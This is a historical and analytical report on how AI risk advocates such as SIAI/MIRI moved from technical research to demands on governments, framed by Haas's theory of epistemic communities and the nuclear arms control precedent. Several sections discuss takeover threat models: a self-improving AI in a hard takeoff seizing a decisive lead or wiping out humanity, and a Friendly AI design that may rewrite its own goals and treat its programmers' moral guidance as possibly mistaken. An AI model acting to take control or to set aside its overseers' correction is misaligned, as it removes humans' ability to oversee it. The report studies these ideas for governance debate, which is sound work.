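# How AI risk advocates moved from research alone to demands on governments

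## What an epistemic community is and what counts as its policy enterprise

AI risk advocates are the people and organisations who, from about 2000, warned that machines smarter than humans could cause a catastrophe, and who worked to prevent one. For over a decade, most of them asked nothing of governments. They did technical research or raised money for it, and tried to persuade other researchers. In the 2010s they began studying how institutions might steer AI, then signed statements of principle, and eventually asked governments to act.

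Three organisations recur in this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It promoted Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals are and remain good for humans, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the human future, especially threats to human survival, and led it until the university closed it in 2024. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and put much of their effort into conferences and open letters.

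Political scientists call networks of experts whose knowledge bears on policy "epistemic communities", from the Greek word for knowledge. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. Scholars of international relations mostly use the definition that Peter Haas gave in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), which has four conditions, the last being a common "policy enterprise". How much there is to explain about AI risk advocates' late turn to governments depends on what Haas meant by that phrase. The turn needs explaining if they met the other three conditions years before the fourth, but there is much less to explain if they had a policy enterprise all along.

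### Haas's four conditions

For Haas, an epistemic community is a network of professionals whom others recognise as experts in a field that matters to policy. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but society has to value the knowledge they claim. The other conditions concern what the members have in common. The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases Haas studied, illustrate each of these.

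1. Members share normative and principled beliefs, values that give them a reason to act together. An ozone scientist might hold that the health of people not yet born is worth some cost to the chemical industry now.
2. They share causal beliefs about what produces the problem. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it. Haas wants these beliefs to connect possible policy actions with outcomes, so agreement that the layer is thinning would not be enough. The scientists also need a view of what would happen if countries stopped making the gases.
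3. They share notions of validity, standards for weighing evidence in their own field. Atmospheric chemists trust instrument readings, and models that fit the readings, over a manufacturer's assurance that its product is harmless.
4. They share a policy enterprise, which Haas defines as "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems". Members direct their professional skill at those problems, presumably because they are convinced that human welfare will gain. The ozone scientists, for their part, helped identify specific measures for countries to adopt.

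Haas deliberately leaves the standards of validity to the community's own members. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had wanted epistemic communities to submit to tests of reality that outsiders could recognise, but Peter Haas doubts that such universal tests exist. A group can therefore meet all four of his conditions and still be mistaken, and he says explicitly that these communities supply consensus but not necessarily truth. Classing AI risk advocates as an epistemic community would not show whether AI is dangerous.

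Haas focuses on experts' influence, which he thinks starts from policymakers' uncertainty. A minister facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what would serve the country, or even the minister's own career. Officials often admit this and consult experts only after a crisis or shock. The experts explain causes and effects, which may change what the government thinks its interests are. Some of them take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem can then outlast the crisis.

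### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

Haas uses a figure made of two grids to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that try to shape policy. One grid sorts groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and principled beliefs. The other sorts them by whether their members agree on a base of knowledge and have "common interests", which is how Haas describes the policy enterprise here. The two grids combine as follows.

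| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Unshared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Shared | Unshared | Consensual | Unshared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
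| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Unshared | Unshared | Disputed or absent | Unshared |

Economists as a whole are a profession. They share methods but have no common view of what those methods are for. Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community within the profession, since they agree on how economies fail and work on projects to fix those failures. Bureaucracies differ from epistemic communities in motive, because Haas‎ takes them to act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. A member of an epistemic community may well work in a bureaucracy and use its leverage, but to pursue the community's goals.

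Interest groups are harder to tell apart from epistemic communities, since both want particular policies and cite evidence for them. Haas distinguishes them by how they would respond to anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. His example is the management of whaling, where cetologists (scientists who study whales), whaling industry managers and environmental lobbyists all took part in the debate. Suppose a new survey had found a stock of whales to be far larger than the cetologists believed. By Haas's test, they should have dropped their case for a low catch limit. An environmentalist who objected to all whaling would have had no reason to change position, and neither would a manager with a fleet to pay for.

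The test is attractive but hard to apply to a current movement, because it concerns what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. Haas also observes that members' networks and institutional ties strengthen their commitments and inhibit them from recanting, which is a reason to doubt that they would pass. His evidence is that atmospheric scientists employed by a corporation stuck to their findings on ozone even though these ran against the company's immediate economic needs. This is good evidence of independence from an employer, but giving up a belief that all one's colleagues hold is different and probably harder.

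### Nuclear arms control

In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, one of Haas's companion cases, Emanuel Adler (1992) studied the Americans who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. Adler argues that with no nuclear war to observe, political leaders based their expectations on theories and abstract models supplied by an American epistemic community. The case is a natural comparison for AI because the experts were reasoning about an event that nobody had seen.

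Many of its members were economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. Others were physicists who had begun their careers in the wartime laboratories. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, wrote two influential reports on how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling brought in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will choose. Roughly, they argued that a country that could lose its weapons to a surprise attack has a motive to fire them first in a crisis, so each side is safer when both sides' weapons are secure. They drew two conclusions that most senior American officers found odd. Neither side should threaten the other's missiles, and neither should defend its own cities, because a country with a good enough defence could strike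 without fearing retaliation.

The theory took shape between about 1958 and 1960. In the fall of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on it. An enlarged edition sold 20,000 copies and went into a second printing, which was unheard of for such specialised work. The community also had people close to power. Jerome Wiesner had directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence, whose conclusions convinced him that no defence could really protect the American population in a global nuclear war. He then joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee and later became President Kennedy's science adviser.

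Soviet military planners showed no interest at first, and in November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile-defence system. American scientists were already putting their case to Soviet colleagues. Early that year, two of the Americans had submitted a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference, a regular meeting of scientists from both blocs. A joint Soviet-American study group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted the defences considered dangerous under the theory.

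Adler concludes that the American government negotiated on the basis of the community's ideas and that these ideas became the seed of the treaty. He also records that Soviet leaders had other motives. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted their parity with the United States put in writing, and hoped to save money for the civilian economy. A government that expects to lose a race in missile defence has reason enough to sign a treaty on it, so tracing the experts' ideas into the text does not settle how much of the text those ideas caused.

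The arms controllers also disagreed among themselves. Adler describes them as several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. Some scientists wanted full disarmament and backed arms control as a temporary measure. Members of an epistemic community can evidently disagree about their ultimate goal and still press for the same treaty. People close to AI risk have noticed the precedent. A post titled *The emergence of cooperation* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, recommends Adler's article and describes the arms controllers as similar to that movement in many ways.

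### Two readings of "policy enterprise"

The arms controllers clearly had a policy enterprise, since they wanted particular weapons limited and told officials so. It is less clear whether a group has one if it studies a danger for the public good but makes no requests.

On a loose reading of Haas, a group that does research to prevent harm has a policy enterprise even if it asks nothing of governments. His definition includes "common practices" directed at problems, and research is a practice. Chemists who spent ten years measuring ozone in the hope of preventing harm would have a policy enterprise before any of them wrote to a minister. Haas gives this reading some support near the end of the article, where he allows that the members of any knowledge-based group, even a discipline or a profession, may share a policy enterprise. Whole disciplines seldom want anything in particular from a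 government, so if they can have a policy enterprise, having one must require fairly little.

On the strict reading, the community must want something from policymakers, and more of the article supports this reading. Haas lists "proposing specific policies" among the activities of epistemic communities. In his figure, professions lack the common interests that he equates with a policy enterprise, which is hard to reconcile with the later remark about disciplines. He also writes that members are reluctant to deal with policy agendas outside their common enterprise, which makes little sense unless the enterprise is itself some kind of agenda. Adler, in the same journal issue, words the condition as "a common policy project". Adler and Haas's conclusion to that issue, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (1992), treats the communities as sources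 of policy innovation whose shared goals governments may select. Twenty years later, Cross restates the idea as experts who persuade others of their causal beliefs and policy goals. In Cross's version, the goals must come from the experts' knowledge, because experts whose goals come from elsewhere lose their authority with the people they advise.

A defender of the loose reading could fairly reply that contributors to the 1992 issue set out to study experts who influenced international policy, so the experts they found had policies to offer. The contributors would never have noticed a community that only did research, so its absence from the collection is poor evidence that Haas meant to exclude it.

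Neither reading makes Haas wholly consistent, but the strict one is the better guide here, mainly because the loose one excludes so little. Almost any research institute with a charitable purpose would satisfy the loose reading from the day it opened, so it would make no sense to ask whether a group took up a policy enterprise late.

Even the strict reading leaves open whom the experts must address. Cross argues that much of the literature wrongly assumes that epistemic communities address only states, when they increasingly try to persuade companies and other rule-making bodies. Ahmadzai (2022), in *The Challenges of Epistemic Communities in Shaping Policy*, lists confusion over this point among the reasons the concept stagnated. The distinction matters in practice for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. An advocate who asks a company to delay a product has a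 policy goal in Cross's sense but has made no demand on a government.

### Five steps from a proposal to a shared demand

This report uses its own five-step scale, set out below, to date the change, which took well over a decade and can't be dated well with a single yes-or-no condition. Neither Haas nor the other scholars of epistemic communities discussed above have such a scale. The steps differ in who is addressed, what they are asked to do, whether outsiders could check that they had complied, and who backs the request.

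| Step | Addressee | Act requested | Can outsiders check compliance? | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's proposal | Anyone, often the general reader | Anything from a vague hope to a detailed scheme | Sometimes | The author |
| Governance research | Other researchers, and officials who care to read it | None necessary | Only if the study recommends something definite | The authors, seldom their employers |
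| A statement of principles | A whole field, or everybody | Respect for general aims | Rarely | The signatories |
| A demand on a state | A named government or intergovernmental body | A specified action | Usually | Whoever signs, perhaps one organisation |
| A demand the community shares | The same | The same action from all who ask | Usually | Most of the community's leading members and organisations |

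The nuclear scientists left examples of each. The appeal for a truce with the Soviet Union that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1949 was one famous man's proposal and committed nobody else. Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) was governance research, because it analysed what kinds of agreement would make war less likely and a reader could learn from it without joining a campaign. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 is a borderline case, but it belongs with statements of principle. Its eleven signatories urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully, but they addressed all governments at once and named no measure that any particular one should take.

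A demand on a state looks more like the 1969 campaign against Safeguard, a missile-defence system that President Nixon wanted to build. Its opponents asked the United States Congress to refuse the money, and the members' votes were public. The campaign's demand also came close to being one the community shared. The strategist Herman Kahn, who took the other side, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence, or advised the government part-time, were against missile defence. As an opponent, Kahn had no reason to flatter the scientists by exaggerating their unity, but he did have a reason to make the debate look lopsided.

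Outsiders can check compliance with a request if people who disagree about the policy would still agree on whether the addressee had carried it out. "Governments should make sure that AI is safe" fails this test because the two sides would dispute what "safe" means. A request to license every AI system trained with more than a stated amount of computation passes. Rules with such a cut-off are called compute thresholds. A request for a government to hold back can also pass if it names a specific act, such as voting down a particular bill. Saying nothing to governments does not count as a request.

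A researcher who signs a letter does not commit their institute, and an institute that signs does not commit its rivals. No fixed number of signatures makes a demand the community's own. Because Adler allows for factions, unanimity seems too much to require. A demand can therefore still count as the community's if a few prominent members dissent, but not if the leading organisations are openly split over it.

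The steps run from least to most commitment, but a movement does not have to take them in order. For example, the American government proposed to the United Nations in June 1946 that an international authority take charge of atomic weapons production, more than a decade before the theory of arms control appeared. The proposal drew on a report that scientists had helped write.

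## The case for research alone, 2001 to 2010

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the American proposal of 1946 as a precedent, although it had come to nothing. His article in the magazine *Wired* was about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so that the damage from one accident or malicious act could spread everywhere, and he doubted that anyone could build a defence in time. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should not develop the most dangerous of these technologies and should give up some of the research that leads to them.

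Joy knew someone would have to enforce relinquishment. He pointed to biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972 banned them. He thought inspectors could check laboratories and companies similarly, though nobody had tried inspections that extensive. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report abuses. On the five-step scale, this was an individual's proposal. Joy mostly wrote that "we" should relinquish, without saying which government should do what.

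Others who expected equally dramatic technology rejected Joy's call for relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the transhumanist Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to surpass human limits, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable but recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, so it was possible to oppose relinquishment and still support rules. Joy's essay also had some effect outside these circles. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits it with alerting many watchdog groups, one of which, ETC, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research.

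SIAI published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) in June 2001, about a year after its founding. Yudkowsky wrote mostly about how to design an AI's goals, but near the end he assessed three policies. He gave regulation and relinquishment a minus sign, and gave a plus sign to selective support, which means speeding up the technology one prefers. SIAI had therefore considered asking governments for rules and decided against it, for reasons it published. Distrust of government may have made those reasons more persuasive to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't determine whether they were good.

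### Why delay looked dangerous

All three verdicts depend partly on a forecast about computing power. In 2001 Yudkowsky estimated that a single chip performed around a billion operations per second, and that this doubled every couple of years. He argued that the more computing power programmers have, the less clever they need to be to build an AI. With enough of it, they could use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many programs and keeps the most successful, and they would not have to understand the result. Eventually someone might create an AI by accident. Making an AI Friendly would not get easier in the same way, because that takes understanding more than speed.

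On this view, each year of waiting adds to the number of people who could build an AI but not a Friendly one. Yudkowsky thought that once computing power was superabundant, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers first became fast enough for any AI at all.

He also worried that fear would make people choose badly. A plan with a 5% chance of eliminating the danger and a 95% chance of leaving humanity with a 90% risk of catastrophe has an overall risk of about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). A plan with a 20% risk is far safer, but someone who finds any such risk unacceptable may prefer the first plan because it might eliminate the risk entirely.

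The arithmetic is right, but the forecast leaves out what researchers could learn in the meantime. Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory with time and experience. If a slowdown gave people ten more years to work on Friendliness, they might be better prepared even though computers had become faster. Whether a delay helps depends on which grows faster, the theory or the number of people who could build AI without it, and he estimated neither rate. SIAI, later renamed MIRI, would eventually ask governments for such a delay.

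### The argument against regulation

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that talent already provided some protection, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. In his view, a government review board could help only if it understood the problem better than at least one of the leading projects. If it understood the problem better than just one of six such projects, it could correct that one, but it would also impose its ideas on five teams that knew better.

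This assumes that people who are good at making AI powerful will also be good at making it safe, and willing to do so. A brilliant engineer may think the danger is imaginary. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by listing the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary as a separate quantity. He also conceded that funding might matter more than talent, in which case safety would depend on how many AI researchers had accepted a workable theory. His later comments count against the assumption. In a discussion with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, recorded in *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that a reasonable level of concern was far beyond anything he saw in existing AI projects.

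Yudkowsky expected legislators to do worse than researchers because he thought the rules that sound safest are the wrong ones. Most people who discussed the subject wanted commands that a machine cannot disobey, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Yudkowsky instead recommended an AI that could rewrite all of its own code, including its goals, and that would treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that could be mistaken. A legislator who pictured a machine trying to seize power would see both features as loopholes and close them, but Yudkowsky thought no restraints would help once an AI had stopped wanting to be Friendly. He did not rule out that Congress could come to understand the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone relied on it.

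The argument is reasonable against laws that prescribe a design, but legislatures can pass other kinds of laws. They can hold a paint factory liable for poisoning a river without telling the owner how to make paint. Similarly, they could require AI developers to report their work, submit to tests or pay for damage without judging a theory of machine goals.

Fourteen years later, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who took the danger seriously, still thought the rules were too hard to write. Common Dreams' *Why Future Doesnt Need Us Revisited* (2015) quotes an interview in which he said he knew of no large movement for regulation "because we don't know how to write such regulation." His remark supports Yudkowsky's view that no good law was available. It gives no reason to think that one never would be, and not knowing how to write a rule is normally a reason to study the matter.

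Yudkowsky also doubted that a court could tell whether anyone had obeyed a law requiring Friendly AI. He compared AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check for the encryption fairly easily and, with more effort, for some features of a Friendly design, but could hardly establish whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their own motives when they taught the AI what was good. Yudkowsky likened such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning programs made of cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not grasp the idea would write code that merely looked modular. He concluded that no law could be both objectively verifiable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.

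He may well be right about that, but very few laws guarantee the result they aim at. Aviation rules are worth having even though they don't guarantee that every plane lands safely. Later proposals for compute thresholds bear directly on this premise because they give up the guarantee in return for something outsiders can check. A court can find out how much computation a company used without knowing what the resulting system will do. Yudkowsky could have answered in 2001 that a cap on computation would delay AI without making it any friendlier, but the question would then be whether delay is useful.

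His remaining objection was that politics would corrupt the research. Once officials had endorsed one theory of Friendliness, its supporters could defend it by influence instead of argument, and he expected even his own theory to need improvement. He also argued on ethical grounds that a bright idea does not entitle anyone to power over other people. He preferred informal pressure from colleagues who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

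Informal pressure has the least effect on projects that ignore their critics, and those projects most need correction. In 2001 SIAI hoped to win other projects over to Friendly AI. But Open Philanthropy recorded Yudkowsky saying in 2013 that he had never had much hope of making some random project safe by showing it MIRI's results when it was about to destroy the world. He said the people in charge would have to have cared from the beginning. If so, persuasion works only on people who are willing to listen early, and the 2001 argument included no way to deal with the others. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, was already arguing in the early 2000s that the remedy had to be political.

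### The reply to relinquishment

Yudkowsky thought regulation was possible but harmful, and he did not believe relinquishment could happen. He objected mainly to Joy's use of the word "we", because humanity has no such unity. If humanity could decide not to develop AI, he argued, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. Growing computing power would meanwhile bring AI within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then of a smaller faction, then of "a lone hacker in a basement".

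He argued that a ban on AI would fail if anyone built it even once, whereas a ban on a technology like cloning can succeed by keeping the practice rare and expensive. A failed ban would also do harm, because the researchers most likely to obey it would be those who cared about Friendliness. The remaining projects would go into hiding, Friendliness theory would stop spreading, and the lead would pass to groups that had never heard of it or did not care. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban could do some of this damage by teaching the public that AI is evil, since people would then see Friendly AI researchers as no different from other AI researchers.

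Joy's best precedent, the convention on biological weapons, supports Yudkowsky here, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that officials would anticipate this kind of cheating. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the question at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets thought that if the United States prevented the development of AI at home, a foreign power would be more likely to build it first.

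But Yudkowsky set a very demanding test for relinquishment. Before he would believe that anyone could halt computing worldwide, he wanted to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. That has not happened, but treaties and inspections have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine, when many more could have built the weapons. A ban that some AI projects evaded would still matter a great deal, by his own reckoning, if it kept the number of projects near ten instead of a hundred.

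Later events have only partly supported Yudkowsky's premise about computing. Computing power kept growing, as he said it would, but the leading AI systems of the 2020s came from companies that trained them on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, not from basements. A government can find a data centre, and only a few firms can make the best chips, so enforcement looks more practical than it did in 2001. That may change, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which is roughly the decline in difficulty that Yudkowsky predicted. Any limit would therefore have to tighten over time.

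### The argument for selective support

The main advantage Yudkowsky claimed for selective support was that it brings benefits before its supporters have gained any particular amount of political power, and each new supporter adds to those benefits. A donor who pays for a year of research gets that research even if nobody else contributes, whereas a bill with 49 votes in a chamber of 100 normally changes nothing. SIAI, then a year old and with little influence over any government, applied the policy by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt the idea and circulating the theory as widely as it could.

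But research can have thresholds too. Two thirds of a theory of Friendliness might protect nobody if the missing third is what keeps an AI's goals stable. A harder problem is that the policy works only if its supporters can speed up the technology they like without speeding up the one they fear. Work on Friendly AI draws attention to AI in general, and some of the people it attracts may care more about building AI than about making it Friendly.

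People in the field still argue about whether this happened. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a discussion on a website for AI safety researchers, one participant cites a claim that Shane Legg learned of the idea of human-level general AI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Another participant replies that giving talks and making introductions was a separate decision from trying to build a Friendly AI, and doubts that the attempt did much to accelerate the race. The second participant adds that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in AI risk in 2000.

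That reply is a better defense of the in-house project than of selective support, which included spreading ideas among people who might build AI. DeepMind's founders might also have found another investor within months. Still, the episode undermines any confidence that a small group can choose which technology its efforts will accelerate.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

By 2008 Yudkowsky had a more general argument for working in small groups, which he set out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate, then asked what would have to be true of AI for each strategy to be the right one.

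| Strategy | Who must act | What it can do to a technology | When it would fit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough will, talent and money for a specific task | Speed it up | The first AI past some threshold settles the outcome, or a single Friendly AI and human institutions can fend off all hostile ones |
| Majoritarian | Most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations | Slow it down | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones |
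| Unanimous | Everybody, since a few defectors can ruin it | Halt it | One AI can destroy humanity despite its Friendly rivals, and no AI can stop people from building more |

Yudkowsky dismissed strategies that require everyone's cooperation as unworkable, and Joy's relinquishment is generally one of these. Strategies that need only a majority sometimes succeed, he wrote, but they take decades, a great deal of effort and some luck. People overestimate the odds because history books describe the movements that had an effect and omit the far larger number that had none. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

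That comparison is less favourable to local strategies than it looks, because it sets an achieved political change against a hundred million dollars to spend on a technical task that Yudkowsky described as extremely difficult. His figures show that a local strategy is easier to start, but not that it is more likely to succeed.

The chapter's stronger argument is about speed. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve itself might behave like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, one initial improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can grow without limit as long as the average holds. A tiny difference in design could therefore determine whether an AI stalls or far surpasses humans. He used the term "first-mover effect" for the case in which the first AI past such a threshold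 determines the future, either by wiping out humanity or by preventing any hostile AI from doing so. Its lead might be tiny. In one of his examples, an AI wins because it develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival.

If things go that way, a law that makes most AIs Friendly is not enough, because the one that matters may be an exception. One project is enough, provided it gets Friendly AI right at the first attempt and before a less careful project succeeds. Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore favours a local strategy. But if progress turned out to be gradual, he suggested, the law might require researchers to report publicly how they meant to make their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. He had made no such exception when he argued against regulation in 2001.

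He admitted that he could not prove there would be a sudden jump, though he thought it the most likely outcome. He still argued for preparing for one, because an AI that stays Friendly through very rapid growth should also stay Friendly through slow growth, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If no jump came, he argued, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy later.

The comparison works for engineering but not for politics. Yudkowsky himself says that a majoritarian strategy takes decades to build from nothing. People who work only on theory until they are sure that progress is slow may end up with a sturdy design but no political movement, and too little time to build one. To keep that option open, somebody would have had to start the political work early.

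Other writers doubt the first-mover effect. *Utopia in the Fog*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a single AI could gain control of the world but finds little argument for expecting this by default. If several AI systems advance together over years, the table's majoritarian row becomes the relevant one, and legislatures become relevant too.

Hughes (2008), from inside the same circle, also defended a role for government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, he told a meeting of people who worked on catastrophic risks that their community had a libertarian bias and overlooked the dangers of having too little government. He wanted them to work with existing international bodies and cited the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries control exports of weapons and of certain civilian goods with military uses, including supercomputers.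 If Yudkowsky developed "some kind of supercomputer", Hughes said, nations had a right to keep it from being exported to North Korea.

Export controls show that restricting a technology doesn't always require nearly every country to cooperate, since the countries that make the goods can slow down the rest. But export controls would do nothing about a dangerous AI built inside a participating country, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky most. Hughes also recalled raising cybersecurity at the previous year's Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, and finding that nobody wanted to discuss it. That is one speaker's impression of an audience, but it shows that SIAI's circle had heard the case for international regulation by 2008.

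### SIAI's position in 2010

By 2010 SIAI's view of treaties was slightly less dismissive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction for newcomers, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cite Joy as someone who wanted global regulation and restriction. They reply that AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear dangers, and that countries would want both these benefits and the advantage over their competitors. They argue that this would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce, and give this as a reason SIAI mainly promoted Friendly AI.

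"Difficult to enforce" is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's in 2001, when he called relinquishment implausible to the point of impossibility. It is also easier to defend, since a government that expects AI to make it rich and powerful has an obvious motive to cheat. But every arms control treaty limits something its signatories want. Such treaties usually depend on whether each side can detect cheating early enough to respond, and the paper does not discuss how anyone might monitor AI development.

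The paper does, however, list subjects that deserve research, and several concern institutions. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that social scientists study legal frameworks for brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain as software. Under "institutional improvements" they write that "Major technological risks are ultimately navigated by society as a whole." They ask for better forecasting and for methods of international cooperation on AI, so that countries can avoid an arms race won by whoever is most willing to sacrifice safety for speed. They cite a 2009 conference paper by co-author Carl Shulman, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*.

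These requests are for governance research. The paper invites co-authors, visiting fellows and other collaborators, but it names no government and proposes no treaty. SIAI described itself as too small to do all the necessary research and hoped to get others started. Technical work also remained prominent in later discussions of strategy. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series of posts, lists possible interventions that include a Friendly AI team, methods of confining an AI, and differential technological development, which is closely related to selective support.

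## Early calls for regulation and the dispute of 2003

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called for rules on AI in the same year that SIAI published its case against them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He shared Joy's pessimism about a ban because he thought voters would find the prospect of wealth without work too tempting. But he expected them to approve a law requiring intelligent machines to love all humans, much as they approve of safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

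### Who would choose an AI's goals

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard made the argument on two mailing lists where Yudkowsky and others discussed superhuman AI. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called SIAI's neglect of politics a fundamental error. Hibbard accepted that the breakthrough ideas would come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning. But wealthy organisations, he argued, would soon get those ideas by reading them, buying them or hiring the people who had them, and the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars. Whoever paid for the computer would decide what the AI was for, and companies would want profit while governments would want political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make elected governments restrain these organisations, through an agency that monitored AI development and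 enforced rules.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He saw "nothing to fight over", because anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that represented all of humanity. In his view, people who thought the important question was who would give the orders did not understand AI well enough to build one that obeyed them. With enough computing power, they might still create an AI by brute force, and it would kill everyone, including them.

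This depends on a judgement of character. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". But a company that knows how to build an AI for all humanity can still prefer one that works for its shareholders, and many brilliant people have designed weapons for one side in a war. Hibbard was also right about who would own the largest systems.

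Yudkowsky made a better point about rules when he said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them themselves. He also thought Hibbard was relying on "an extremely different model of AI", and he listed and rejected six assumptions behind it. Hibbard answered them one by one on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky took Hibbard to assume | Hibbard's answer |
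|---|---|
| AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", since intelligence includes foreseeing long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but nobody will keep the essential ones secret from powerful organisations |
| There will be no "first" AI and no hard takeoff (a very rapid rise to superintelligence, driven by an AI improving itself) | He asked where this came from, and said his book dealt with how AIs would evolve |
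| Giving an AI morals is easy, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | The public expects them to do this for nuclear power, though regulating AI will not be simple |
| Officials can understand the design choices that matter, and society's conflict of interest with developers over them outweighs the developers' greater competence | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

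Some of these assumptions were caricatures, but the one that there would be no hard takeoff was close to what Hibbard believed, and his answer did not address it. On 23 May Ben Goertzel, who led an AI project called Novamente, wrote that this was the main division in the debate. In his view, regulation and peer review might help in a soft takeoff, with AI arriving gradually, while SIAI's proposals were more relevant to a hard one. Three days later Hibbard said he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a rapid explosion of intelligence, partly because a machine would need a great deal of experience to acquire judgement. That would give the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to act. Yudkowsky had already said that he might dismiss AI without rapid self-improvement as "ordinary politics".

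Much of the dispute over government regulation was about how fast AI would progress, but a forecast of speed does not settle whether to regulate. Slow progress gives officials more time, though they may still be unable to judge an AI design, while fast progress leaves governments no chance to respond afterwards, which is a reason to pass rules beforehand. Hibbard did not argue for early rules on that basis. He wrote that people who expected a very fast takeoff need not worry about regulation, because it would come too late. He also thought that regulating AI at its 2003 stage would be "counter-productive", as nobody was close to building real intelligence.

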